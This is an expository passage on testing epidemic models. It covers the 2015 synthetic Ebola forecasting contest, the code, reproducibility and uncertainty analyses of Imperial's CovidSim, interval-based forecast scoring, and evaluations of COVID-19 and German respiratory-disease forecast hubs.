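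Sixteen academic groups and government agencies formed eight teams, which made forecasts at five points in each outbreak from September to December 2015. They predicted cases for the next one to four weeks, the size and timing of the peak, and the final total, and they estimated quantities such as the reproduction number. There were 140 targets in all. Each team gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value half the time, without seeing the other teams' entries.

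The typical team missed the weekly case count by 40%. A simple statistical extrapolation from recent weeks missed by 57%. Averaging the eight teams' predictions cut the error to 30%, and giving more weight to teams with better records cut it to 27%, better than any single team. The organisers calculated the weighted average after the contest, using only each team's performance up to the time of each prediction. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable. The model that had generated the outbreaks still missed by 24% when researchers refitted it without knowing the original settings.

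More complicated models were not more accurate. Two of the three best teams used models with only two parameters, and so did the worst team. The best teams all fitted their models to a short, recent stretch of the outbreak, so their forecasts did not rely on earlier transmission rates that no longer applied. The worst team fitted a simple growth curve to all the data from the first week onward. When it later added one parameter to allow growth slower than exponential, its predictions improved significantly. Viboud and colleagues concluded that a model's accuracy depends on how it is calibrated as well as on what it contains.

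Because the organisers had set the reproduction number, they could check the teams' estimates of it, which nobody could do for the real epidemic. At the first prediction point the estimates ranged from 1.0 to 2.7, although the true value was between 1.5 and 1.6 in every scenario. If the number were 2.7, a government would have to prevent more than 60% of transmission to stop the epidemic growing, but at 1.0 it would have to prevent almost none. The estimates varied partly because the teams had not agreed on a method. Predictions of the final total were even worse at that stage, with errors of 260% to 800%. By the second point, just before the peak, they were within about 20%.

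The teams were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true number of weekly cases 38.6% of the time on average, instead of 50%. Two of the teams gave ranges only about a tenth as wide as their estimates. The team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine gave ranges about 160% as wide as its estimates, and its stated uncertainty was among the most accurate although its best estimates were among the least. A hospital planning for a bad week would want the more accurate range, even with a poorer central estimate. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018) explain the team's approach in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*. The team fitted a model with random variation by a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo and made its forecasts from the whole sample of plausible parameter values.

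The models did poorly on the longer-term forecasts in Scenario 4, although their short-term errors were modest. Noise in the reports produced a false dip in cases, which most models fitted as a fall in transmission, so they predicted a peak when growth was about to resume. Estimates of the peak's timing were typically eight weeks out, compared with zero weeks in the other scenarios, and all the models underestimated the final size. Even the model that had generated the outbreak produced the same error when the researchers refitted it to the noisy data. In 2014 CDC had projected uninterrupted growth in Liberia when cases were about to fall. The teams in 2015 made the opposite error for a similar reason, because in both cases the recent reports did not show what would happen next.

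Success at forecasting an artificial outbreak shows only that one model can predict another, and the agent-based model that generated the outbreak may share mistakes with the entries, for example about how people behave at funerals. Viboud and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the generating model had already reproduced the real epidemic's spread across the counties of Liberia and Guinea. Each scenario was also a single run, so some teams may have done well by luck. Later work that trains forecasting programs on simulated outbreaks also depends on the simulator, and *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* acknowledges that such data are only as realistic as the simulator and its model of reporting errors.

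The RAPIDD contest asked teams to predict the course of a simulated outbreak, but not how a policy would change it, which matters most when choosing a policy. The organisers could have run the same outbreak with and without extra treatment units, which nobody could do in Liberia, and asked teams to predict the difference. Policymakers told the organisers that the things they most wanted to know, such as the final size of an epidemic that has just begun, were also the hardest to predict. They also wanted quick answers to practical questions, such as how many treatment beds to install and where. Only one of the eight teams, the one with an agent-based model, consistently made predictions for individual counties.

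## 2020 to 2021: testing the code and the uncertainty of CovidSim

In March 2020 British ministers needed results from modellers within days to decide how far to restrict daily life to slow COVID-19. The best-known results came from Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, which used an agent-based model called CovidSim. Over the next year programmers, physicists and specialists in uncertainty each tested a different aspect of the model.

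### What the model projected

In *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States under several sets of restrictions. They adapted a model that the group had built to plan for pandemic flu. The program creates a population with households, schools and workplaces that match census and other data, and distributes people by real population density. With the team's settings, about a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

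The virus was new, so the team had to take its values from early and partial evidence.

| What the team assumed | Value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4, with other runs from 2.0 to 2.6 | Early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan |
| Incubation period | 5.1 days | Studies of early cases |
| Share of infected people who die | 0.9% (95% interval 0.4% to 1.4%) | Cases in China, adjusted for age |
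| Share of hospital patients who need critical care | 30% | Early reports from Britain, China and Italy |
| Share of critical-care patients who die | 50% | Opinion of clinicians |

Ferguson's team also had to assume how people would respond to each restriction. When schools close in CovidSim, contacts within pupils' families rise by 50% and contacts in the community rise by 25%. When the government asks everyone living with a sick person to stay at home for 14 days, half of households comply. The team described its assumptions about the restrictions as plausible and mostly pessimistic.

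Report 9 compares two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, so that fewer people need hospital care at the same time. Suppression pushes the reproduction number below 1 and keeps it there. The table gives the main results for Great Britain with R0 at 2.4. Hospitals could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak need for intensive-care beds |
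|---|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times the supply |
| Mitigation: three months of case isolation and household quarantine, with distancing by the over-70s for a month longer | About 250,000 | At least 8 times |
| Suppression: case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by everyone | 85,000–98,000 | About twice |
| Suppression: case isolation, distancing by everyone, and closed schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 | From a quarter to slightly more than the supply |
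| Suppression: all of these measures together | 8,700–39,000 | From a quarter to about the whole supply |

The suppression rows cover two years. In these runs, the government brings in distancing and closures when new intensive-care cases pass a weekly trigger, and lifts them when cases fall far enough. The ranges show how the results change as the trigger rises from 60 to 400 cases a week.

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They had reached this view only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and Britain suggested that patients would need twice as much intensive care as planners had assumed. They estimated that distancing would be needed at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. Britain locked down a week later, though Report 9 had not simulated a full lockdown, which also stops people going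 to work.

The 510,000 deaths were a scenario projection, like CDC's 1.4 million Ebola cases, and the team called the scenario's conditions unlikely. A much simpler model produces a similar figure. CovidSim projects that 81% of the population would be infected in this scenario, and the three SIR equations with the same R0 give 88%. With a population of about 65 million in Great Britain and a death rate of 0.9%, those percentages imply between 470,000 and 515,000 deaths. The detail in CovidSim matters for the lower rows of the table, which depend on who still meets whom when schools are closed and households are in quarantine.

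The projection was also much less certain than it looks as a single figure. Using the low or high end of the team's own interval for the death rate, with nothing else changed, would move it to about 230,000 or 790,000. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* uses Report 9 in a discussion of "incredible certitude" in pandemic modelling. Report 9 warns of "very large uncertainties" about transmission, policies and behaviour, but its summary gives the projections without ranges.

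### What Imperial published, and the attack on the code

Imperial released a 20-page report that summarised the method and referred readers to earlier papers for the model's basic structure. The report had not been peer-reviewed and came without the code. A cleaned-up version of the program appeared on GitHub in April. The files that reproduce the report's tables followed around the start of June (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, 2020, *CovidSim Report 9*). Imperial had still not released the original program when Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh published their re-run of the simulations in October.

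Criticism began within weeks of the code's release. In *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts*, Boland and Zolfagharifard (2020) reported the views of David Richards and Konstantin Boudnik, two executives at the software company WANdisco. Richards and Boudnik complained that a single file contained 15,000 lines, when good practice is to spread them over hundreds of files. Programmers could not test the parts separately, and a change in one place might affect any other part. They also believed that the model was written in Fortran, an old programming language, and that running it on different computers would probably give different answers.

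Some of this was mistaken. The program is in C, although John Carmack, a well-known video-game developer who helped clean it up, thought parts looked machine-translated from Fortran. Carmack ran the code through tools that search for errors and found that it did better than a lot of more modern code. He and others fixed bugs, mostly in parts of the code that the simulations did not use.

The complaint about different answers was more serious. Two runs of an agent-based model should normally differ by chance. But a computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed should always give the same sequence, so two runs with the same seed should produce exactly the same epidemic. If they differ, something other than the intended randomness is affecting the results, and programmers will find it hard to tell an error from chance.

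Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found a fault of this kind. CovidSim can save its network of households, schools and workplaces to a file and read it back later. A run that read the file should have matched the run that created it, but the results were quite different. The developers supplied a fix and said that users should average many runs with different seeds. That is good advice, but it does not excuse the fault, and Report 9 gave results from single runs.

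Michael Wooldridge, who heads Oxford's computer science department, reviewed the dispute in Communications of the ACM. He listed further complaints, including missing comments in the code and assumptions that readers could find only by working backwards from it. He thought the criticism of the software engineering was perhaps justified, but ugly code was not necessarily wrong. According to Wooldridge, Ferguson's defence was that there had been no time for anything better. That may be fair for March 2020, but the group had been developing the code for more than 13 years. Wooldridge recommended building and openly testing a national pandemic model in advance.

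### Running the program again

CODECHECK is a project in which an independent person runs the code behind a scientific paper and certifies whether it gives the published results. Its co-founder Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, tested Report 9 on the university's computers, and CODECHECK (2020) issued the certificate on 29 May. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, Eglen's output files were identical to those Ferguson supplied for comparison. Most differences from the numbers in Report 9 itself were under 5%.

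Imperial gives three reasons for these differences. The new code produces the same output each time for a given seed and number of parallel processes, it uses slightly different population data, and the new results average ten runs, while Report 9 used one. Eglen worked with the rewritten program, so the certificate shows that the public code and files roughly reproduce the published tables. The University of Cambridge noted that he did not review the epidemiology.

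In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, outside researchers Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) used the original, unreleased code to reproduce Report 9's results exactly, but only on Microsoft's cloud service. They could not get the same numbers on a Linux machine, and they did not investigate why because Imperial no longer supported that version. Their test showed that Report 9's numbers came from the program, and that the critics were right that the type of computer could affect the results.

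Report 9 ended up unusually easy to reproduce by the standards of the field. In *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024) could fully reproduce only four of 100 randomly chosen modelling studies.

For *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), mostly physicists at Edinburgh, ran the public code on several types of computer with the inputs from Report 9. They wanted to reproduce the report's results and to find out what else ministers could have learned from the code in March. Averaging ten runs for each policy, they got essentially the same deaths and bed numbers as the report. Separate runs differed by about 5% in total deaths and by about five days in the timing of the peak, so chance caused little error in the national results, but it could shift the date of an outbreak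 in an individual town by months.

They also pointed out a surprising result in Report 9's tables. With R0 at 2.4 and an early start, case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the over-70s cut total deaths by 49%. Adding school closures reduces the cut to 29%, or roughly 100,000 more deaths. In the simulation, closures protect young people for three months but leave most of them susceptible. When schools reopen, infections surge among the young and then spread to older people as their distancing ends.

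To see whether children infecting relatives at home explained the result, Rice's team raised the infection rate within households to an extreme level, but it hardly changed the outcome. The result comes from assuming that the measures end after a few months and that no vaccine ever comes. Regulators approved the first vaccines in December 2020, which made delaying infections much more valuable than it is in these runs. One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre worried that people would take such statements out of context and apply them to the wave then under way.

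Rice's team also found an error in the documentation. Report 9 describes the closure policy as closing all schools and three-quarters of universities, but the input file for that policy did not close universities at all. The re-run agreed with the published table, so finding the error required comparing the file with the text. The motto in the ODD protocol is meant to prevent this type of mistake.

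Rice and colleagues then compared the model's results with recorded deaths. The two matched well when R0 was between 3.0 and 3.5, and they wrote that CovidSim would have given a good forecast if the Imperial team had started with an R0 of about 3.5. They described the model as "independently validated and verified". In the terms used here, they had verified it in part and then calibrated it, because they chose R0 and the starting level of the epidemic after seeing the deaths. They acknowledged that changing other inputs could also have made the model fit the data.

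### Why a reproduced number can still be wrong

Eglen and the Edinburgh team ran Imperial's public code on other computers, but neither wrote a new program from the published description. An error in the logic of CovidSim would therefore have affected their results as well, just as anyone who reran the imaginary city's program, with its double-counted school contacts, would get the same wrong answer.

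Inputs can be wrong even when the code is correct. *Epidemic interventions* reports that the Imperial model assumed cases were doubling every five days, while researchers at the University of Manchester thought European epidemics were doubling about every three days. CODECHECK would have certified the model with either doubling time. If COVID-19 patients fill a tenth of a country's intensive-care beds and their number doubles every five days, the beds run out in about 17 days. With a doubling time of three days, they run out in about ten.

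The calibration in Report 9 also could not have determined how fast the epidemic was spreading. The team adjusted the number of early infections until the simulation reproduced the total number of deaths by 14 March, but a slow epidemic that began early and a fast one that began later can produce the same total.

The death rate raised a similar problem. Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist at Oxford, argued in the Telegraph in May that two extreme versions of the epidemic fitted the data. In one, the virus killed about 1% of the people it infected, and fewer than 10% of the country had caught it by the lockdown. In the other, it arrived about a month earlier, killed as few as 0.01%, and had already infected more than half the country. The two versions produce similar numbers of deaths up to March but imply very different policies, because in the second the epidemic is nearly over.

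Gupta said that antibody tests, which show who has already had the infection, would make it possible to decide between them. By June, random testing in Britain had found antibodies in about 5% of people. That may have been an underestimate, because some people with immunity do not test positive, but it is far from half. These results settled a question about the model that could not have been answered by inspecting its code.

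### Varying inputs one at a time, and together

A simple sensitivity analysis moves one input up and down, keeps the others at their usual values, and records how much the output changes. The imaginary city's team did this when it reran its model with infectious periods from five to ten days. The method is easy to explain and takes little computing. CovidSim has 940 inputs, so a low and a high run for each, plus one central run, makes 1,881 runs.

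Changing one input at a time while holding the others at their usual values can also miss the inputs' effects entirely. Suppose a model's output is Y = X1 × X2, where each input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1 and has a usual value of zero. If X2 stays at zero, Y is zero whatever the value of X1, and the same happens the other way round. The analyst would conclude that neither input has any effect. Yet Y is 0.81 if both inputs are 0.9, and −0.81 if one is 0.9 and the other is −0.9.

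Testing and isolation can depend on each other in an epidemic. If a city has no tests and nobody isolates, providing tests alone changes nothing, because people who test positive carry on as before. Persuading people to isolate after a positive test also changes nothing on its own, because nobody is tested. Doing both may cut transmission a great deal.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis avoids the problem by moving all the inputs at once. The analyst gives every input a range of plausible values, runs the model with many combinations, and measures how widely the output varies. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure. The analyst then divides it among the inputs with the indices that the mathematician Ilya Sobol devised:

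```
first-order index of X_i:  S_i = Var( E[Y | X_i] ) / Var(Y)

total index of X_i:        T_i = 1 − Var( E[Y | all inputs except X_i] ) / Var(Y)
```

E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i has a particular value and the other inputs vary. To get the first-order index, the analyst calculates this average for each value of X_i, takes the variance of those averages, and divides it by the variance of the output. An index of 0.4 means that X_i on its own accounts for 40% of the output's variance. The total index also includes every effect that X_i has in combination with other inputs.

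When an output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the first-order indices add up to 100% of the variance. If Y = 3X1 + X2, with the same ranges as before, X1 accounts for 90% of the variance and X2 for 10%.

For the product Y = X1 × X2, the average square of each input is 1/3, so the average square of Y is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The mean of Y is zero, so 1/9 is also its variance. If X1 is fixed at any value, say 0.9, the positive and negative values of X2 cancel and Y averages zero. This average is the same for every value of X1, so the first-order index of X1 is 0. The first-order index of X2 is 0 for the same reason. All of the variance comes from the two inputs acting together, so the total index of each is 1.

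An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would therefore make the same mistake as one who varied the inputs one at a time. But first-order indices add up to 1 when inputs do not interact, so the analyst could tell from a sum of 0 that something was missing, but could not tell this from one-at-a-time runs.

Trying every combination of just three values for each of 19 inputs would take more than 1.1 billion runs. Varying one input at a time is feasible because it leaves out nearly all of these combinations.

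### What moved CovidSim's results

Edeling and colleagues applied variance-based analysis to the public version of CovidSim. They simulated case isolation, household quarantine, general distancing and closures together, the policy in Report 9 closest to what Britain did.

They counted 940 inputs in the program's files. Many, such as the vaccination settings, had no role in these runs. With advice from the Imperial team, they picked 60 to examine, covering the disease, the restrictions and the geography of contacts. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in it as equally likely. *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, published by CWI, the Dutch research institute where Wouter Edeling works, describes the inputs as varying by up to 20%. After three exploratory rounds, they kept 19 of the 60 inputs and varied them all together in the final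 analysis.

To avoid a billion runs, the team used a method called dimension-adaptive stochastic collocation. It starts from a single run with every input in the middle of its range. It then tries new values of each input and fits a polynomial, a formula that approximates CovidSim, to the results so far. The program adds more runs for an input only if the polynomial predicts the new results badly, and some of these runs change several influential inputs together. Most of the runs therefore go to the inputs that affect the results most. The team used 3,000 runs on a supercomputer for each of two scenarios, and calculated the Sobol indices from the final polynomial.

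| | Strict scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases at which distancing and closures start / stop | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Variation in output compared with average variation in inputs | 3 times | 2 times |
| Share of variance from the three most influential inputs, each acting alone | About 50% | About 67% |
| Share from all 19, each acting alone | Just under 80% | About 90% |

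The three inputs were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and how far distancing reduces contacts in the community. The latent period mattered most at the start, when it controls how fast cases grow, and its influence then faded. The other two depend on how people behave, and CWI (2021) points out that governments can influence them. For a health department, this result shows that surveying how quickly sick people isolate would reduce the uncertainty more than collecting better data on geography.

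For the strict scenario, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths, and the public version of CovidSim gave 9,500. The average across the 3,000 runs was almost twice as high. The Report 9 figure lay near the lower edge of the range that contained 68% of outcomes, so roughly five-sixths of the outcomes were above it, and a few were five or six times as high. In the looser scenario, a single run with Report 9's inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the model could reach that number in under 200.

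Exponential growth explains much of this lopsidedness. If cases double every five days, they increase 64-fold in 30 days. If the growth rate is 10% higher, they increase about 97-fold, and if it is 10% lower, about 42-fold. The upward error is about 50% larger than the downward error, so a single run with every input at its middle value tends to give a lower result than the average of many runs with varied inputs.

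Headlines about the study tended to cite its figure of 300%, which means that uncertainty in the output was about three times the uncertainty in the inputs. This ratio divides the variation in the output, to which all 19 inputs contribute, by the average variation in a single input. Multiplying 19 such inputs together would by itself give a ratio of more than four. The figure shows that a CovidSim projection without a range is misleading, but not that the program is unusually unstable.

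The input ranges are a matter of judgement. Edeling's team set the limits for one household input 20% away from its usual value and remarked that 15% would have been just as reasonable. An input with a wider range accounts for a larger share of the output variance. Sensitivity analysis also doesn't cover the modellers' choice of question. Analysts who use a related practice called sensitivity auditing ask who framed the question and why.

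### What the study held fixed

Edeling and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty comes from not knowing the correct input values. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's design, such as processes it leaves out. Scenario uncertainty is doubt about the conditions being simulated, including the restrictions in force and how the epidemic started. They put R0 in this group.

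The team measured only parameter uncertainty. R0 stayed fixed within each scenario, so the number that researchers had disputed most in March 2020 was not among the 19 parameters. The team ran a second scenario to illustrate how much the choice of scenario matters, but two scenarios are too few to measure it. They also left the model's structure unchanged. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* describes CovidSim's network of contacts as relatively simple and says that the details of how it represented restrictions were often unclear. Varying the model's inputs cannot show how much a different network would change the results.

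This leaves out a lot, as a comparison with real deaths shows. In the strict scenario, the whole distribution of projected deaths was clearly too low. The looser scenario came closer to the observed deaths but still did not capture them well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both, which agrees with the finding by Rice's team that R0 was higher and the epidemic began earlier than Report 9 assumed. Edeling's team also estimated from data when the restrictions would have started and stopped, and got similar results when they reran the analysis with those values.

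If 19 uncertain inputs vary together and the resulting range still misses the real outcome, the main error lies in something that did not vary. Even a wide range can therefore understate the uncertainty if it accounts only for parameters.

This was an imperfect test of Report 9, because Britain did not switch its restrictions on and off at those thresholds. Edeling's team also stressed that the Imperial group had never claimed its inputs would reproduce the deaths of the coming months. Critics in the press said the Imperial model overestimated deaths. Nobody could check that for the projection of 510,000 deaths, because the country locked down, but the projections based on conditions closer to the real ones turned out too low.

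### The Imperial team's response

The Imperial group gave Edeling's team reasons for including or leaving out each input and commented on the selection as the work went on. Ferguson answered questions, and he also advised Rice's team and shared data with it. Peter Coveney of University College London, who led the uncertainty study, told the University of Amsterdam (2020) that the Imperial modellers had done "the best job possible under the circumstances". He recommended running such models many times with different inputs, as climate scientists do, and reporting a range of results. Edeling and Crommelin also argued for making the uncertainty explicit when governments use models.

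Imperial was much less patient with the critics of the code. A spokesman told the Telegraph in May 2020 that the team rejected "the partisan reviews of a few clearly ideologically motivated commentators". He said the government had never relied on one model, and that several groups using different models had all concluded that the epidemic would overwhelm the health service. He added that the case for lockdown depended only on the virus being highly transmissible and killing more than 0.5% of the people it infected.

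Agreement between models is useful evidence against a coding error, but weaker evidence that the death rate or the doubling time is right, because several teams may have taken those values from the same early studies. The spokesman's last point is stronger, because the rough calculation of 470,000 to 515,000 deaths needs little more than those two facts.

How much the errors mattered depends on the decision the model was informing. In March 2020 ministers had to choose between mitigation and suppression. Report 9 projected that even under the best mitigation policy, hospitals would need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as they had. If that estimate were two or three times too high, the beds would still run out. The conclusion would have been wrong if the virus had been something like a hundred times less deadly, as in Gupta's second version, but the antibody surveys made that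 very hard to believe. A higher R0 made mitigation look worse, because the government would have to prevent about 71% of transmission to stop growth at an R0 of 3.5, compared with 58% at 2.4.

The same model was a poor guide to what would happen under suppression. The projection of 8,700 deaths in two years assumed that restrictions would begin when intensive-care units were admitting 60 patients a week. To match the real epidemic, Rice's team had to set its simulations so that about 15,600 people had died by 9 April, most of them infected before the restrictions began.

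## 2020 to 2026: comparing forecasts and scenarios with events

Researchers compared CovidSim's projections with recorded deaths after ministers had already used the projections, and they had to choose which of the many runs to treat as the prediction. The test is fairer if modellers commit beforehand to a dated range for an outcome that anyone can later look up. Dozens of teams did this every week during the COVID-19 pandemic.

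### Collecting forecasts in advance

Before 2020, CDC's FluSight challenge for seasonal flu, a similar project on dengue, and the 2015 contest on artificial Ebola outbreaks had each collected forecasts in a standard format. In the flu and dengue projects, every team assigned probabilities to the same set of bins, each covering a range of possible outcomes. Past seasons show which bins make sense for flu, but in spring 2020 nobody knew whether a state would report ten deaths in a week or several thousand, so no one set of bins would have suited every place.

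CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in early April 2020. For each place and each of the next four weeks, teams submitted a median and 11 prediction intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. A 90% interval is a range that the team expects to contain the outcome nine times in ten. The organisers kept the submissions in a public archive, which held over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week they also combined the latest forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which CDC published.

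### How to score a range

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, and it should be about 90% for 90% intervals. Much lower coverage means the forecaster is overconfident, and much higher coverage means the intervals are wider than necessary. But a forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage with useless intervals, by giving a range of zero to a billion nine weeks out of ten and an impossible range in the tenth.

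The interval score also takes account of width, and lower scores are better:

```
interval score = (u − l)
               + (2/α) × (l − y)   if the outcome y is below l
               + (2/α) × (y − u)   if the outcome y is above u
```

The lower and upper ends of the interval are l and u, and α is the probability the forecaster gives to outcomes outside it, 0.1 for a 90% interval. Suppose two teams forecast next week's hospital admissions, one with a 90% interval of 100 to 200 and the other with a 90% interval of 50 to 300, and hospitals then admit 230 people. The first team scores 100 for the width plus 20 × 30 for missing by 30, or 700. The second scores 250 for the width and has no penalty. If hospitals had admitted 150 people, the first team would have had the better score, 100 against 250.

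The multiplier of 20 encourages forecasters to report their intervals honestly. Raising the upper end by one admission always adds 1 to the score, but it also takes off 20 if the outcome would otherwise have been above the interval. Raising it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above one in 20, so the best upper end is where that chance is exactly 5%. The same reasoning at the lower end leaves a 90% chance that the outcome falls inside the interval. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight used a score that also gave credit for near misses, which was easier for health officials to interpret but was not proper.

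Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine a team's median and all its intervals into a weighted interval score:

```
weighted interval score = [ ½ × |y − median| + sum over intervals of (α/2) × interval score ] / (K + ½)
```

K is the number of intervals. The weight α/2 keeps the high penalties for observations outside the widest intervals from dominating the score. The table continues the example, and both teams now give a median of 150 and a 50% interval as well as the 90% interval.

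| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 130–170 | 100–210 |
| 90% interval | 100–200 | 50–300 |
| Weighted interval score if hospitals admit 230 | 58 | 40 |
| Weighted interval score if hospitals admit 150 | 6 | 16 |

The score is in the same units as the data, here admissions. A team that gave only the number 150 would score 80 when the outcome was 230, which is the size of its error. Both teams score better than 80 because their ranges included higher numbers.

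The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the hospital beds needed, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread, when the actual need is 190. The logarithmic score, which FluSight used, depends only on the probability a forecast assigned to the exact outcome, and it slightly favours the first forecast. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favours the second (88 against 104) because its predictions were closer to 190. A hospital preparing for the pessimistic case would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first. Bracher and colleagues add that the choice of score should depend on the consequences of different errors, and that the logarithmic score may be better if a single badly wrong forecast would do serious harm. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting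 disease from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the field's de facto standard.

### The early IHME forecasts

In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began publishing forecasts of deaths and of demand for hospital beds and ventilators in every US state, up to four months ahead. White House officials cited them at press conferences. The forecasts of daily deaths had 95% intervals, so outsiders could test them almost at once.

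Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared the intervals with the deaths that states reported. For the first version of the model, the next day's deaths fell outside the 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states, depending on the day, when about 5% should have. The errors also changed direction between 30 March, when 47% of states reported fewer deaths than the lower limit, and 31 March, when 51% reported more than the upper limit. Forecasts made with newer data were not always more accurate. For 1 April, the intervals forecast three days earlier contained the reported deaths in 43% of states, and those forecast the day before did so in only 24%.

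IHME updated the model several times in April, and the observed values for between 74% and 100% of states then fell inside the next-day prediction intervals. This improvement came largely from much wider intervals, and the central predictions were no more accurate. Marchant and colleagues doubted that ranges so wide could guide decisions about resources. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and the share of states inside them the next day dropped to 45%.

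IHME's forecasts missed partly because states report deaths in batches, so a model could follow the epidemic well and still miss a single day's count. But IHME's intervals were for daily deaths and should have allowed for uneven reporting. Other models did no better on this kind of test. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) examined four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State and found that only 10.2% of predictions came within 10% of the count. It recommended specifying such tests in advance, as researchers do for a clinical trial.

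### The Forecast Hub's record

The organisers of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub told teams beforehand which outcomes they would score and which source of death counts they would use. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. It included the 28 models whose teams had submitted complete forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks.

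One of the 28 models was a simple baseline. Its median forecast for every future week was the latest weekly number of deaths, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. A model that cannot beat this baseline adds nothing to the latest count. Teams had skipped different weeks and states, some harder to forecast than others, so Cramer and colleagues compared models on shared forecasts and rescaled the results so that the baseline scored 1.

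| Model | Outcomes inside 95% intervals | Outcomes inside 50% intervals | Weighted interval score relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| IHME's later model | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

The ensemble, which for most of the period was the median of all the teams' forecasts, had 39% less error than the baseline. It was the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every place. Eighteen of the 28 models scored better than the baseline overall. Coverage alone is not enough to judge a model, since a model can have nearly the right coverage and still make very large errors, as the last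 row of the table shows. IHME's later model beat the baseline, but its intervals were still far too narrow.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week. Most of the increase in error came from outcomes above the prediction intervals, because the models did not allow enough for new waves.

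The models also did badly when the trend changed. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Health departments most need forecasts in those weeks, but Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring turning points alone, because a model that predicted a surge every week would score very well in a test restricted to surges.

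Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections by several weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% prediction intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the case models did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same, and questioned whether CDC should host them on its website.

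How well individual death models appear to have performed depends on the evaluation method. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, applied a technique designed for checking expert judgement to 2021 forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead. The technique treats each model as a statistical hypothesis and calculates how surprising the outcomes would be if the model's stated probabilities were right. By this test most models did worse than a naive baseline, often because their ranges were narrow and wrong. Colonna and colleagues also object that values of the weighted interval score have no direct intuitive meaning. But the CDC ensemble performed well in their test, so both evaluations support relying on a combination of models rather than a single one.

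### Germany's 2024–25 season

Health agencies still use the hub format, and modellers now share software for running hubs. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes these tools and suggests that the COVID-19 hub could have started even earlier if they had existed in 2020.

*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, November 2026) describes a German hub in which eight models forecast visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Officials revise the most recent counts as late reports arrive, so the teams first estimated the true current figures and then forecast from those. The estimates were mostly reliable, though some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break.

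The forecasts were well calibrated overall, with outcomes falling inside the intervals about as often as they should, and most models beat simple benchmarks. Many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, some predicted a peak in late January, but it came in mid-February. A hospital that scheduled leave around such a forecast would have been short of staff at the peak. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but, unlike in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

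### Why nobody can score a scenario directly

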